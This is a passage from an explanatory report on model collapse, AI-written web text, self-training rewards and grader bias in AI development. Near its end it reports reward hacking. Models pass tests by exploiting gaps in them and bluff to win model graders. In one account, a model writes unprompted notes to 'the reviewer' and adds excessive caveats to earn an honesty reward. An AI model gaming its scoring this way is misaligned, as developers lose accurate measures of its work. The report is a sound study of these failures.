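Even so, the later models were far better at predicting Wikipedia text than the model before fine-tuning, so they had learned something from generated text. The team generated that text with beam search, which probably made the losses worse because it looks for the most probable continuation and so leaves out unusual wording more often than random sampling would. To check whether repetitive phrases were the cause, the team penalised repetition, but this doubled the perplexity.

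*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) ran a similar test on a newer model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with about 28,000 short professional biographies. In each round of the harshest version, the model wrote new biographies, trained on them and then discarded them. After five rounds, its score on the MMLU knowledge test had fallen from 42% to 32%. When the model wrote whole biographies from a few examples instead of completing the openings of real ones, the score fell to 25%, the same as random guessing. Some of this loss may come from training a small model only on biographies.

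This experiment also shows how a developer could miss the damage. Perplexity improved in every round, from 16 to about 11, but Proskurina and colleagues measured it on each round's own training text, which had become easier to predict. After one round of completing real biographies, the MMLU score had hardly changed, but the gap between the model's accuracy on men's and women's occupations had grown by a fifth. Tests of average performance can therefore miss early harm to less common cases.

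### Replacing the old data or adding to it

In most of these experiments, each generation loses access to the original data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens if developers keep everything and add the new output to it. They used linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Each generation's model labels the same inputs with its predictions plus some random noise, and the next model learns from those labels. The expected error after n generations is:

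- if new data replace old data: c × n
- if all data accumulate: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

Here c is the error of the first model, which learned from real data only. Replacing the data adds another c to the error in every generation. When data accumulate, the newest of n batches makes up only 1/n of the total, so its noise affects the model's parameters 1/n as much and adds only c/n² to the squared error. The total error therefore never exceeds π²/6 times c, or about 1.64c.

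The table also includes a case in which developers discard the old data but generate a larger dataset each time, n times the original size in generation n. The error then grows roughly as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, so it rises slowly but has no upper limit.

| Generations | Replace data | Replace with ever larger datasets | Accumulate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
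| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, argue that the same limit applies well beyond linear regression.

Experiments with language models fit this pattern. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. When each new model trained only on stories written by the previous one, the error on held-back stories rose with every generation. When the team added the new stories to the old ones, the error stayed the same or fell. Models trained on the accumulated stories also trained for longer, so the team ran another test in which the replacement dataset grew to the same size. Performance still declined, but more slowly. Image and molecule generators also avoided collapse when the data accumulated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4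 wrote the original TinyStories dataset, so even the successful language models learned entirely from AI-written text, though the original stories came from much stronger models, as in distillation.

Models can avoid collapse and still not improve, however. In the regression example, the tenth model learns from ten times as much data as the first, yet its error is 55% higher. Ten times as much real data would have cut the error to about a tenth. The generated data therefore added noise but no information. Similarly, a developer could train on a mixture of human and AI-written text without causing collapse but would still be short of human text.

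### The effect of cautious writing

The limit on the error also depends on how the model picks its words. Users usually run language models at a temperature below 1, which makes likely words more likely. The model raises each word's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If one word has a probability of 90% and another 10%, a temperature of 0.7 lowers the less likely word to about 4%. A model that learned from this output and wrote at the same temperature would use that word 1% of the time, and the next model would use it 0.2% of the time.

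Accumulating data does not fully solve this problem. In *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning*, Benati, Londei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on old novels and kept adding its output to the data. When the model generated text at a temperature of 1, the error rose by 0.0001 per generation. At 0.7, it rose by 0.0087, about 90 times as fast. Chance errors at a temperature of 1 partly cancel out, but a low temperature shifts the output in the same direction every generation.

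Benati and colleagues reduced the damage by also training each model on some of its own output sampled at a high temperature, which keeps unlikely words from disappearing. This stopped the decline in their small models but only slowed it in GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. After 15 generations, GPT-2's perplexity was about 980 with the extra training and 1,960 without, so both versions had become useless. The result is a reason to be wary of automatic training loops without selection, but few developers would keep retraining a model that had declined this much.

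### Can a small share of synthetic data stop progress?

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports a more worrying theoretical result, that adding more data eventually stops improving a model if even a small, fixed share of the data is synthetic. Performance improves without limit only if that share shrinks towards zero. Giving synthetic examples less weight doesn't generally help unless the weight also shrinks towards zero.

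A simple average shows why. Suppose a researcher estimates an average from n data points with a variance of 1, but a share s of them comes from a source whose average is too high by 1. The expected squared error is 1/n + s². The first term is sampling error, which falls as n grows. The second term comes from the bias and does not fall as n grows.

| Data points | No biased data | 1% biased | 10% biased |
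|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |
| 1 million | 0.000001 | 0.000101 | 0.010001 |

If 1% of the data is biased, growing the dataset from 10,000 to a million points only halves the error instead of cutting it to a hundredth.

The proof in *Strong Model Collapse* relies on assumptions that may not hold for frontier models. The paper analyses linear regression, including a version that stands in for simple neural networks. It assumes that the total amount of data grows without limit while the synthetic share stays fixed. It also defines synthetic data as any data whose distribution differs from that of the test data. This definition includes human text drawn from a different distribution, and developers already train on plenty of that.

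How much the limit matters in practice depends on how wrong the synthetic data are. If the biased source in the example were off by 0.1 instead of 1, a 1% share would add an error of only 0.000001. Larger models can make the problem worse, but the theory predicts that this effect may reverse once a model is large enough to fit its training data exactly.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang et al., 2025) describes a test by Dohmatob's team in which 1% synthetic data was enough to harm GPT-2 small, a language model trained on simple stories. But in their own, larger pre-training experiments, Kang and colleagues found that a single round of training on synthetic data did not necessarily make models worse, so the 1% result is not a general rule.

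### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Researchers also disagree because they use "model collapse" to mean different things. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. Three define collapse as error on real data that rises sharply, rises at all, or grows without limit. Four concern the model's output: its variance shrinks, whole categories vanish or blur together, rare cases disappear, or the model invents things unlike anything in the original data. Under the eighth, collapse means that extra data help less than the usual scaling law predicts.

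The same result can therefore count as collapse in one paper but not in another. In an experiment on generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because it had stopped rising. Likewise, Schaeffer and colleagues point out that in an earlier version of the OPT-125M experiment, perplexity rose, fell back and settled at 12.5% to 50% above its starting point. The error did not grow without limit, but the later models wrote text that the original almost never would.

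Their main objection is that the most alarming experiments delete all earlier data after each generation, which no serious developer does. They still consider the loss of rare cases a real threat. The public record supports their claim about how developers treat old data. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) found that the developers of the Llama, GPT and Phi models had reused older datasets and added new material. Most companies stopped publishing such details after 2023, but they have no obvious reason to throw away data that worked.

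Vu and colleagues also point out that the web contains text from many models, not just the one a developer is updating. In their theory and experiments, models could learn things missing from their own data by training on each other's output. If one company has private data on chemistry and another has private data on law, some of that knowledge can reach both companies' models through model-written text on the web. But the models also become more alike, which makes them more likely to share mistakes and blind spots.

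### When a model can't recognise its own output

Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026), in *Language Generation with Replay*, ask whether a model's own output can make learning impossible in principle. They study a game in which an opponent secretly picks a language (a set of valid sentences) from a known collection. The opponent reveals one valid sentence at a time, and the model writes a sentence after each. The model wins if, from some point on, every sentence it writes is valid and new.

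In the version with replay, the opponent may also show the model sentences that the model generated earlier, without labelling them. Some of these may be invalid, so when one reappears, the model cannot distinguish a genuine example from one of its old mistakes.

| What the model must achieve | Does replay make it harder? |
|---|---|
| Succeed after a number of examples that is the same for every language | No |
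| Succeed after a number of examples that depends on the language | Yes, for some infinite collections of languages |
| Succeed eventually, however many examples it takes | Only for some collections too large to put in a numbered list |
| Eventually name a whole language that contains only valid sentences | Yes, even for some finite collections |

The methods that work in this game resemble what developers already do, such as cleaning data, filtering output and adding watermarks, which are hidden patterns that identify AI-written text. In the simplest case, the model at first limits what it writes so that the opponent can't flood it with the model's own sentences, and later ignores any example it could have produced. In harder cases, ignoring repeated output is not always enough.

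The game assumes a hostile opponent and unlimited time. It also considers only whether sentences are valid, so it can't predict how much a real model's quality would fall. It is mainly useful in practice for showing that the harm depends on what developers want from a model. A model can keep producing new valid sentences even when it could never find a safe description of the whole language.

### Why checking the output changes the result

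In the loops described so far, nobody checks the output before the next model learns from it. A verifier adds information that the model did not have. The selected answers can then be better than the model's average answer, and the next model can learn from them.

Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct answers. The quality of the selected data then depends on how often the model is right and how often the verifier accepts a wrong answer.

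| Model's correct answers | Wrong answers the verifier accepts | Correct answers in the selected data |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | 60% |
| 60% | 10% | 93% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 91% |

A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers equally often doesn't improve the training data. One that rejects most wrong answers can turn mediocre output into good training data, but hard problems need a much stricter verifier because almost all of the model's answers are wrong. Hard problems also take more computation. In the last row, the model has to write about 95 answers for each one the verifier accepts.

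Selecting correct answers doesn't necessarily preserve variety. If a model uses one correct method for 90% of its answers and another for 10%, a verifier that accepts both leaves those shares unchanged, but chance or a low sampling temperature can still eliminate the second method. Yue and colleagues found a similar narrowing after reinforcement learning. A developer can reduce this loss of variety by keeping a fixed number of answers for each method or problem, rather than keeping answers in proportion to how often they occur.

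A verifier's mistakes also matter more if they follow a pattern. If a test suite always misses the same kind of bug, every generation of training data will contain such bugs, and generating more data will not remove them. This is the same problem as the fixed bias in the simple average. It is harder to avoid when another AI model does the checking, since the two models may make the same errors.

### Synthetic data in pre-training

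Most pre-training text has no right answer for a verifier to check, so the source of the information matters more. When a model rewrites an existing web page as a clear explanation or a set of questions and answers, most of the facts still come from the human author. If the model instead writes a textbook chapter from scratch, the facts come from its own memory, along with any gaps and errors.

Kang and colleagues compared rephrased and textbook-style synthetic text in large pre-training experiments. Models trained on a mix of rephrased and natural text reached a given loss significantly faster than models trained on natural text alone. Textbook-style text often made models worse, even when most of the mixture was natural text, and the harm was greatest with small amounts of training data. These results show that synthetic data don't always harm a model, but that developers can't replace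 human text with just any fluent text a model produces.

Textbook-style data may still be useful for purposes that this test doesn't measure well. The test text comes from many sources, and textbook-style data covers little of that variety. Microsoft's Phi models were trained partly on synthetic textbooks, and later versions added filtered web pages and other human text. A company that mainly wants a small model to reason well might accept a higher loss on forum posts.

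These experiments are much closer to how companies train models than nine rounds of retraining OPT-125M. But they cover only one round of rephrasing, so they can't show what happens if a model rephrases text that another model has already rephrased. Small changes in meaning could build up, as they do in repeated translation. Developers can limit this risk by always rephrasing the original human text.

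### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Checking what a text says may not be enough to make it safe for training. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues on "subliminal learning". The researchers gave a model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate data unrelated to owls. They filtered the data for correct formatting, then fine-tuned another copy of the original model on it. That copy also came to prefer owls. The effect also appeared with computer code, written reasoning and images.

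The trait did not pass to students that started from a different base model. This suggests that the data carried a pattern specific to the teacher's parameters rather than a hidden message that any model could learn. A change that makes a model prefer owls also slightly alters everything else it writes. If a second model started out identical to the first, training it to copy those small differences could shift its parameters in the same direction and give it the same preference.

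A developer could pass on a harmful trait in the same way as a harmless preference for owls. This is most likely inside a company, where staff often build several models from one base and train one on another's output. Removing every example that mentions the unwanted behaviour would not reliably prevent the transfer. Using a teacher model with a different base should help, as should testing the student model's behaviour directly instead of relying on filters. AI-written text on the web is probably less likely to pass on traits, because much of it comes from models with a different base.

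Subliminal learning is not a form of model collapse, because the student may perform its tasks as well as before. Xie and Hu note that the research covers only one round of copying, so nobody knows whether traits fade or grow stronger over many rounds. Subliminal learning could still hold back AI development if a company had to discard a model that had picked up dangerous behaviour from its predecessor.

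### When the harm would be serious

The severe losses in these experiments occur only when each model learns mostly from its predecessor, without enough of the original data and without a reliable check on the output. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from a simple statistical model. In that model, training only on synthetic data always leads to collapse, but training on a mix of real and synthetic data is safe if developers limit the synthetic share.

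Collapse also requires developers to keep training new generations after the results get worse. The experiments continue for a fixed number of generations because they are meant to measure the decline. A company would compare its new model with the old one, and if the new model were clearly worse, it would keep the old one and look for the cause. A developer who still has the original data can train again, though the time and computing power spent on the failed run are lost. Xie and Hu call collapse generally irreversible, but that is true only for someone who has lost the original data.

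Slow damage is more plausible than rapid damage. If AI-written text makes up a steady share of new data and differs from human text in consistent ways, each new batch will improve models less than the same amount of human text would. Models would first get worse at handling rare facts, minority languages and unusual styles, and most benchmarks would not detect the decline.

If all the web text added between 2024 and 2028 were useless for training, the stock of human text in 2028 would be about a third smaller than expected, and developers would use it up only about five months sooner. The effect is small because the supply of web text grows slowly, so most of the stock in 2028 will be text that already existed in 2024. Learning about recent events, discoveries and software is the harder problem, because older text doesn't cover them.

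## Is AI-written material spoiling the web and the research literature?

AI-written text now makes up a substantial part of the web, but there is no public evidence that it has made a frontier model worse. Signs of strain are clearer in the research literature, because reviewers have more papers to judge and fewer ways to judge them quickly.

### How much of the web is AI-written?

In the largest recent measurement, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of the text in training datasets. They estimate that in August 2026, about 24% of pages with at least 500 characters of text contained writing that a language model had produced or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

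Detectors flag some human text and miss some AI text, so the raw share of flagged pages is misleading. With one detector, the correction is:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

The team measured false positives on pages archived before 2022, when hardly anyone published AI-written text. Their main detector, Open Pangram, flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from that period. It detected about 72% of AI-written English benchmark texts. With these error rates, if it flagged 25% of today's English pages, the true share of AI-written pages would be about 30%. The team's own model adds a second detector and lets error rates vary with language, length and type of site.

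The detection rate is the estimate's weak point because it comes from benchmarks, some of which contain only the output of models from around 2023. If text from newer models is harder to detect, the true share is higher than 24%. Open Pangram also detected only 36% of AI-written text in other languages. The team estimates that the second detector, Binoculars, did hardly better than chance on individual web pages.

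Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* reports a much lower figure than the 33% that Visokay and colleagues estimate for English-only pages. Pew ran Open Pangram on 10,000 English pages collected in July 2026, a month earlier, and flagged 10% as AI-written. Pew didn't correct for AI-written pages that the detector missed, and it seems to have used a stricter setting, since it flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If 33% of Pew's pages were AI-written, that setting missed roughly seven in ten of them. Visokay and colleagues also left out very short pages. It is unclear how much each difference matters, so the AI-written share of English pages could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 33%.

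AI-written text makes up a higher share of new pages, because much of the web is older than ChatGPT. Pew flagged over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled newly published websites from the Internet Archive. About 35% were wholly or partly AI-written by mid-2025, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. The paper also tested six common fears about AI text, and the data supported only two: that it narrows the range of meaning and makes writing more cheerful.

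The highest figure comes from the marketing firm Graphite, whose *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* reports that about half of new articles are mostly AI-written, a share that has barely moved since early 2025. Graphite checked 55,400 dated English articles with three commercial detectors, each of which had a false-positive rate below 2% on articles from before ChatGPT. The AI-written share of the whole web can keep rising after the share of new articles levels off, because new pages are still diluting the old ones. But this alone would not explain the acceleration that Visokay and colleagues found. Perhaps AI-written text is still spreading on the many pages that aren't articles.

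A whole website is easier to classify than a single page. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) ran the AI-text detector Binoculars on 15 pages from each of 117,000 English-language sites and combined the scores, so that mistakes on single pages mattered less. In tests, the method mislabelled 0.12% of human-written sites. It classed 20.9% of the sites archived between January and July 2026 as mostly machine-written, up from 2.0% in late 2022. The true share is probably higher, because Binoculars misses text from the newest models.

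| Study | What it counted | Date | AI-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, any language | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All English-only pages | August 2026 | 33% |
| Pew Research Center | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| He and Govindan | English sites that are mostly AI-written | January–July 2026 | 21% |
| Graphite | New English articles | Early 2026 | 50% |
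| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |

### From the web to a training set

These percentages don't measure the share of AI-written text in training datasets, because developers also use books, code and older web pages, and they filter what they collect. In a hypothetical dataset, 20% of the text comes from web pages published since 2022, and AI wrote 35% of that portion. A filter removes half of the AI-written text and, by mistake, a tenth of the recent human text. AI-written web text then makes up less than 4% of the final dataset but still 23% of its recent web text.

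Developers can avoid most AI-written text by using archived copies of the web from before 2022, but those copies contain nothing recent. For newer material, they can record where and when they obtained each page and favour sources with more human writing. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI-written text appears on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked sites and 11.6% of pages from the most-linked ones. On American university and government sites, the share is about 6%.

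Ordinary quality filters are not enough to keep AI-written text out of training data. The pages that He and Govindan counted had all passed the filter for Dolma, an open training dataset. That filter checks for faults that fluent AI-written text doesn't have, such as heavy repetition and too few common words.

*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a way to screen a whole collection of text for AI-written material before training. The program measures the variety of the vocabulary, the frequency of rare phrases, and how much the text's predictability varies across three small language models. It then calculates how far these measurements are from those of a sample known to be human-written. Users don't need to know which model wrote the text.

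The results are promising but come from very small tests. Each trial on AI-written text compared 12 human-written documents with 12 from a small model. A randomly chosen AI-written document looked more suspicious than a human-written one 81% to 97% of the time, depending on which model had written it. None of these models had more than 135 million parameters, so the test is weak evidence about text from a frontier model.

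The first version flagged 21% of clean legal, clinical and encyclopedic samples, against a target of 5%, probably because the team had estimated the threshold from only 15 documents. Using a separate set of 100 clean documents to set the threshold lowered the false alarm rate to between 4% and 7% for every kind of text. However, most of these samples came from templates, and real documents vary more.

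The full check also requires a lot of computation. On one processor core, without the usual speed-ups, it took about 3,700 to 7,000 hours per billion tokens. At that rate, a dataset of 10 trillion tokens would take at least 37 million hours. Running the three language models only on borderline batches of text cut the computation by 62%. Graphics chips would reduce the time further, but the team had none to test.

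Deleting suspicious text can also do harm. Myakala and colleagues hid eight invented facts in a small collection of text, 70% of which was repetitive or AI-written. A model trained on the whole collection still learned seven or eight of the facts, so the filter had almost no damage to repair. When the team deleted the most suspicious 75% of the text, the model learned only five or six, because some of the facts had been deleted too. The experiment doesn't show that contamination is harmless, because the model saw each fact many times, which made the facts easy to learn. But it is a reason not to delete too much, especially since rephrased web pages can help a model learn.

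### Has a frontier model become worse?

No developer has publicly shown that AI-written web text harmed one of its frontier models. The evidence weakly suggests that it hasn't. From GPT-5.3 onwards, OpenAI's models became much better at predicting text held back from training, while the amount of AI-written text on the web was growing quickly. But better methods or more computing power could have hidden some harm.

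Outsiders would struggle to detect such harm. Only the developer could afford to train a frontier model twice, with and without the suspect text. Comparing one released model with the next doesn't help much, because companies change many other things between releases. Companies also usually keep failed training runs secret, and most benchmarks would probably not detect early declines in quality.

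### When a model reads its own answers

AI-written pages can affect a model's answers without retraining. Many chatbots search the web and base their answers on the pages they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) tested what happens when the model itself had written some of those pages.

The researchers started with 1,019 questions and the web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI summaries had cited in answering them. A model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic answered each question ten times using those pages. The researchers then had the model turn one of its answers into an online article, added the article to the sources, and repeated the process for up to 30 rounds. They counted a question as collapsed when all ten answers listed exactly the same things or, if the answers weren't lists, when the two answers in every sampled pair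 were paraphrases of each other.

Of 1,528 simulations, 79.6% ended in collapse. In the most realistic version, the model's articles had to compete with the original pages in a search. The share of questions about products, people or places whose answers collapsed rose from 7% to 74%. When asked for the best streamers on the video site Twitch, GPT-5.2 at first named xQc in half of its answers. After a few rounds it named him every time and no longer named Ninja, another popular streamer. Answers did not collapse in control runs without the model's own articles.

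In another version of the experiment, replacing just one original page with one of the model's articles raised the share of collapsed questions from 3% to 23%. Models cited their own articles 39% of the time, compared with 9% for other AI-written pages and 7% for human-written ones. Better quality explained only part of this gap. Among pages that scored full marks for relevance, organisation and directness, the model still cited its own nearly three times as often.

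The experiment measured variety, not accuracy, so a collapsed answer may still be correct. It also left out new articles by other people, which should slow the loss of variety. Druck and Smith do not claim that collapse is already happening on the real web, but they found that 42.7% of the pages ChatGPT cited for their questions in June 2026 were at least partly AI-written, up from 38.9% in January. Both researchers work for Graphite, which separately reports that AI-written articles largely do not appear in ChatGPT's results. The two findings may differ partly because many of Druck and Smith's questions were about the "best" of something, a common subject of marketing articles.

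A developer can reverse RAG collapse by changing the search, because the collapse doesn't alter the model. It could affect later models if people publish the narrowed answers and developers train on them. AI agents that search for research ideas might also keep finding ones they produced.

### More papers, weaker signals

Language models have made research papers quicker to write. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, studied about two million preprints (papers posted before peer review). They identified likely users of language models from the wording of abstracts. After adopting the tools, these researchers posted about a third more papers on arXiv, the main preprint site for AI research, and over half more on two sites for biology and social science. Some of them might have become more productive anyway, so the tools may not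 explain the whole increase.

The same study found that polished writing has become a worse guide to quality. Papers with more complex language were more likely to pass peer review if they showed no signs of AI help, but less likely if they did. Reviewers who once used the writing as a quick first check now have to examine the work itself, and they have more papers to review.

AI may also draw scientists towards the same subjects. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, but the range of topics shrank by 4.6% with AI use. One likely reason is that AI works best on problems that already have plenty of data. The study covers decades of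 machine learning, so it is mainly about AI as a research tool, not AI-written papers. It also can't fully separate the effect of AI from the effects of its users' ambition or funding.

Two companies that sell AI-text detectors have found direct evidence of careless AI use at machine-learning conferences. Pangram Labs checked 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations and classed 21% as fully AI-generated. GPTZero checked 4,841 papers accepted by the 2025 NeurIPS conference and reported at least 100 invented citations across 51 of them, about 1% of the papers. The citation count is firmer evidence because anyone can look up a reference, but an invented reference doesn't prove that a paper's results are wrong.

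ArXiv has tightened its rules in response to the volume of submissions. Since October 2025, its computer science section has accepted survey articles and position papers only after peer review elsewhere. Since January 2026, first-time authors have also needed more than a university email address to submit to arXiv.

Unreliable AI-written papers probably have only a small effect on frontier AI development. Leading companies keep much of their best research unpublished, and they can test an outside idea before using it in a large training run. They still lose time on bad ideas. If the share of published methods that work fell from 10% to 8%, a company would need to run 25% more experiments to find the same number of useful methods. University researchers and small companies are more vulnerable because they depend more on published work and can run fewer tests. Leading companies could lose more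 time if they let AI agents choose experiments from the literature, since an agent may run many experiments based on a false result.

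## Can flawed rewards and misconduct by models set back their own development?

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs tasks and a way to score the answers, and developers can get both from AI models. Developers have already lost training time because of faulty scores. In 2026, misconduct by models also led OpenAI and Anthropic to halt parts of their training for days or weeks. Public measures show no lasting slowdown, but they are too coarse to detect a delay of a few weeks.

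### How a model comes to score its own work

The most common arrangement is a model grader. A second model, or another copy of the same one, scores each answer, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric. This lets developers apply RL to essays, medical advice and other work that no simple program can check.

A model can also write the practice tasks, or the tests that determine whether a program counts as correct. If the same model writes a program and its tests, the same mistake can appear in both. For example, a model that treats every fourth year as a leap year will write a calendar program with that error and a test that accepts it.

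Majority voting needs no grader at all. The model answers the same question many times, and the most common answer counts as correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the mathematical reason to trust the vote. If each of N answers is independently right with probability p, then:

probability that the majority is right = sum over all k > N/2 of [N! / (k! (N − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k)

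Voting among a model's answers removes random mistakes. If each answer has a 60% chance of being right, a vote among 5 answers is right 68% of the time, and a vote among 101 is right 98% of the time. Below 50%, voting can lower accuracy because it reinforces mistakes the model makes consistently. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, a vote among 101 answers is right only 2% of the time.

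### Why the score can rise while accuracy falls

Suppose a model practises on 100 questions. On 70 of them, it gives the right answer 60% of the time. On the other 30, it gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Training rewards every answer that matches the majority, so the model learns to give the majority answer every time. Accuracy rises from 54% to 70%, because the majority answer was right on 70 questions.

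Voting can't improve the model any further on these questions. But training continues with new questions, on which the model's answers still differ from one another, so it can still gain reward, and the easiest way may be to answer "1" to every question.

| Stage of training | Answers that match the majority | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 54% |
| Most common answer every time | 100% | 70% |
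| Same answer to every question | 100% | Close to 0% |

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) observed this rise and fall in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. At each training step, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 16 problems and earned a reward for answers that matched the majority. For comparison, the team trained the same model with the true answers. They measured accuracy on three sets of competition problems not used in training.

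At its best, self-training roughly doubled the original model's accuracy. On two of the three training sets, it did about as well as training with the true answers. On the third, DAPO, which has 17,398 harder problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. By the peak, the model had practised on between a third and just over half of the problems. When the model was trained with the true answers instead, its accuracy kept improving.

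During self-training, the training score jumped just as accuracy collapsed, so anyone watching only the score would have thought training was going very well. The model had started to write almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer, whatever the question. On an easier training set, the model collapsed after more than two passes over the problems.

The team found three remedies, all with drawbacks. Testing the model on 1% of the DAPO problems showed when to stop training, but this requires about 170 correct answers. Taking the majority answers once, from the original model, kept training stable, but those answers don't improve as the model does. Training on only the easiest third of the problems prevented collapse for three passes and matched ordinary training on the whole set. But this approach leaves out the hard problems, for which people are least able to supply answers.

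Later experiments suggest that the weakness is general. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compares five self-produced rewards on a model with 1.7 billion parameters and concludes that such rewards eventually fail whatever the settings. Majority voting was among the slowest to degrade. Some others led the model to write very short answers or repeat likely words. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only one model remained stable under long training with majority voting, and even that model collapsed after about 200 steps when rewarded for its own confidence.

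All these models are far smaller than frontier models, so the experiments don't show how long a frontier model would keep improving. But a larger model would have the same incentive to give identical answers, because they earn the maximum reward under majority voting however capable the model is.

A model grader can reward the wrong behaviour even without any voting. Suppose a model can either answer carefully or bluff. Its careful answers are right 60% of the time, and the grader accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, for an average score of 66%. Its bluffs are right only 30% of the time, but they sound so certain that the grader accepts 95% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones, for an average score of about 85%. Training on these scores would move the model towards bluffing, even though that would halve its accuracy.

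### Do graders favour their own answers?

Model graders also tend to favour answers they wrote themselves. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models each ranked the same eight answers to medical questions, including their own. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. All eight showed the bias, even those whose answers ranked among the weakest, and neither the quality of the answers nor their order explained it.

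A model's bias toward its own answers is easy to overestimate, because a strong model that gives its answers high marks may be right. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a grader's marks with trusted reference judgments. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the bias persists even with rubrics, which leave less room for opinion. One theory is that models favor their own answers because they prefer wording they find predictable. But among the most predictable texts, the bias was still clear on a coding benchmark, though tiny on a medical one.

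Style and labels probably cause much of models' preference for their own work. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten models judge sets of story requirements chosen from a shared list, so the wording gave no clue to who had chosen them. Without labels, the models no longer preferred their own selections. With labels, they gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, even when the label was false. Developers can easily remove labels, but style is harder to remove because it is part of the text.

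In RL, a grader's bias toward a model's own answers does harm when it raises some of their scores more than others. If the grader gives higher scores to answers with a certain turn of phrase, the model learns to use that phrase more. Raising all the scores equally would do no harm, because training compares the model's answers with one another. The bias can also mislead a developer who uses an existing model to judge whether its successor is better than a rival.

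### Where self-training works

Self-training is much more reliable when something outside the model determines which answers are right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a method called STaR, in which a model writes out its reasoning for problems with known answers and trains on the reasoning that leads to the correct answers. When the model can't solve a problem, it is shown the answer and writes plausible reasoning that leads to it, which also becomes training data.

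Shafayat and colleagues describe another team's system in which a language model writes programming problems of suitable difficulty and solves them. A computer then runs the code, so the model can't make a wrong solution count as correct by agreeing with itself. Shafayat and colleagues' own comparison on DAPO is the clearest evidence for outside checks, because the model and the problems were the same and only the source of the reward differed.

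Most office work and much research cannot be checked against a known correct answer. To improve models at this work with RL, developers have to rely on graders with the weaknesses described above or pay people to check the output.

### What reward hacking costs a developer

An outside check also fails if the model finds a way around it. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at writing a program. Two solve the task, and four pass by exploiting a gap in the tests. Training then reinforces all six, even though four are exploits, and the inflated score may hide this until late in the run. Evaluation results can mislead in the same way, so the developer may choose the wrong model or training method.

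Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to add excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Staff went back to an earlier copy of the model and changed the training environments (the practice tasks, with their tools and scoring).

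The larger setback came in spring, when Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April, it froze all changes to them for about a month and rebuilt the system. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its training mix for exploitable scoring, broken tasks or other faults. Some faulty environments had stayed in use because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

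### From cheating to wider misconduct

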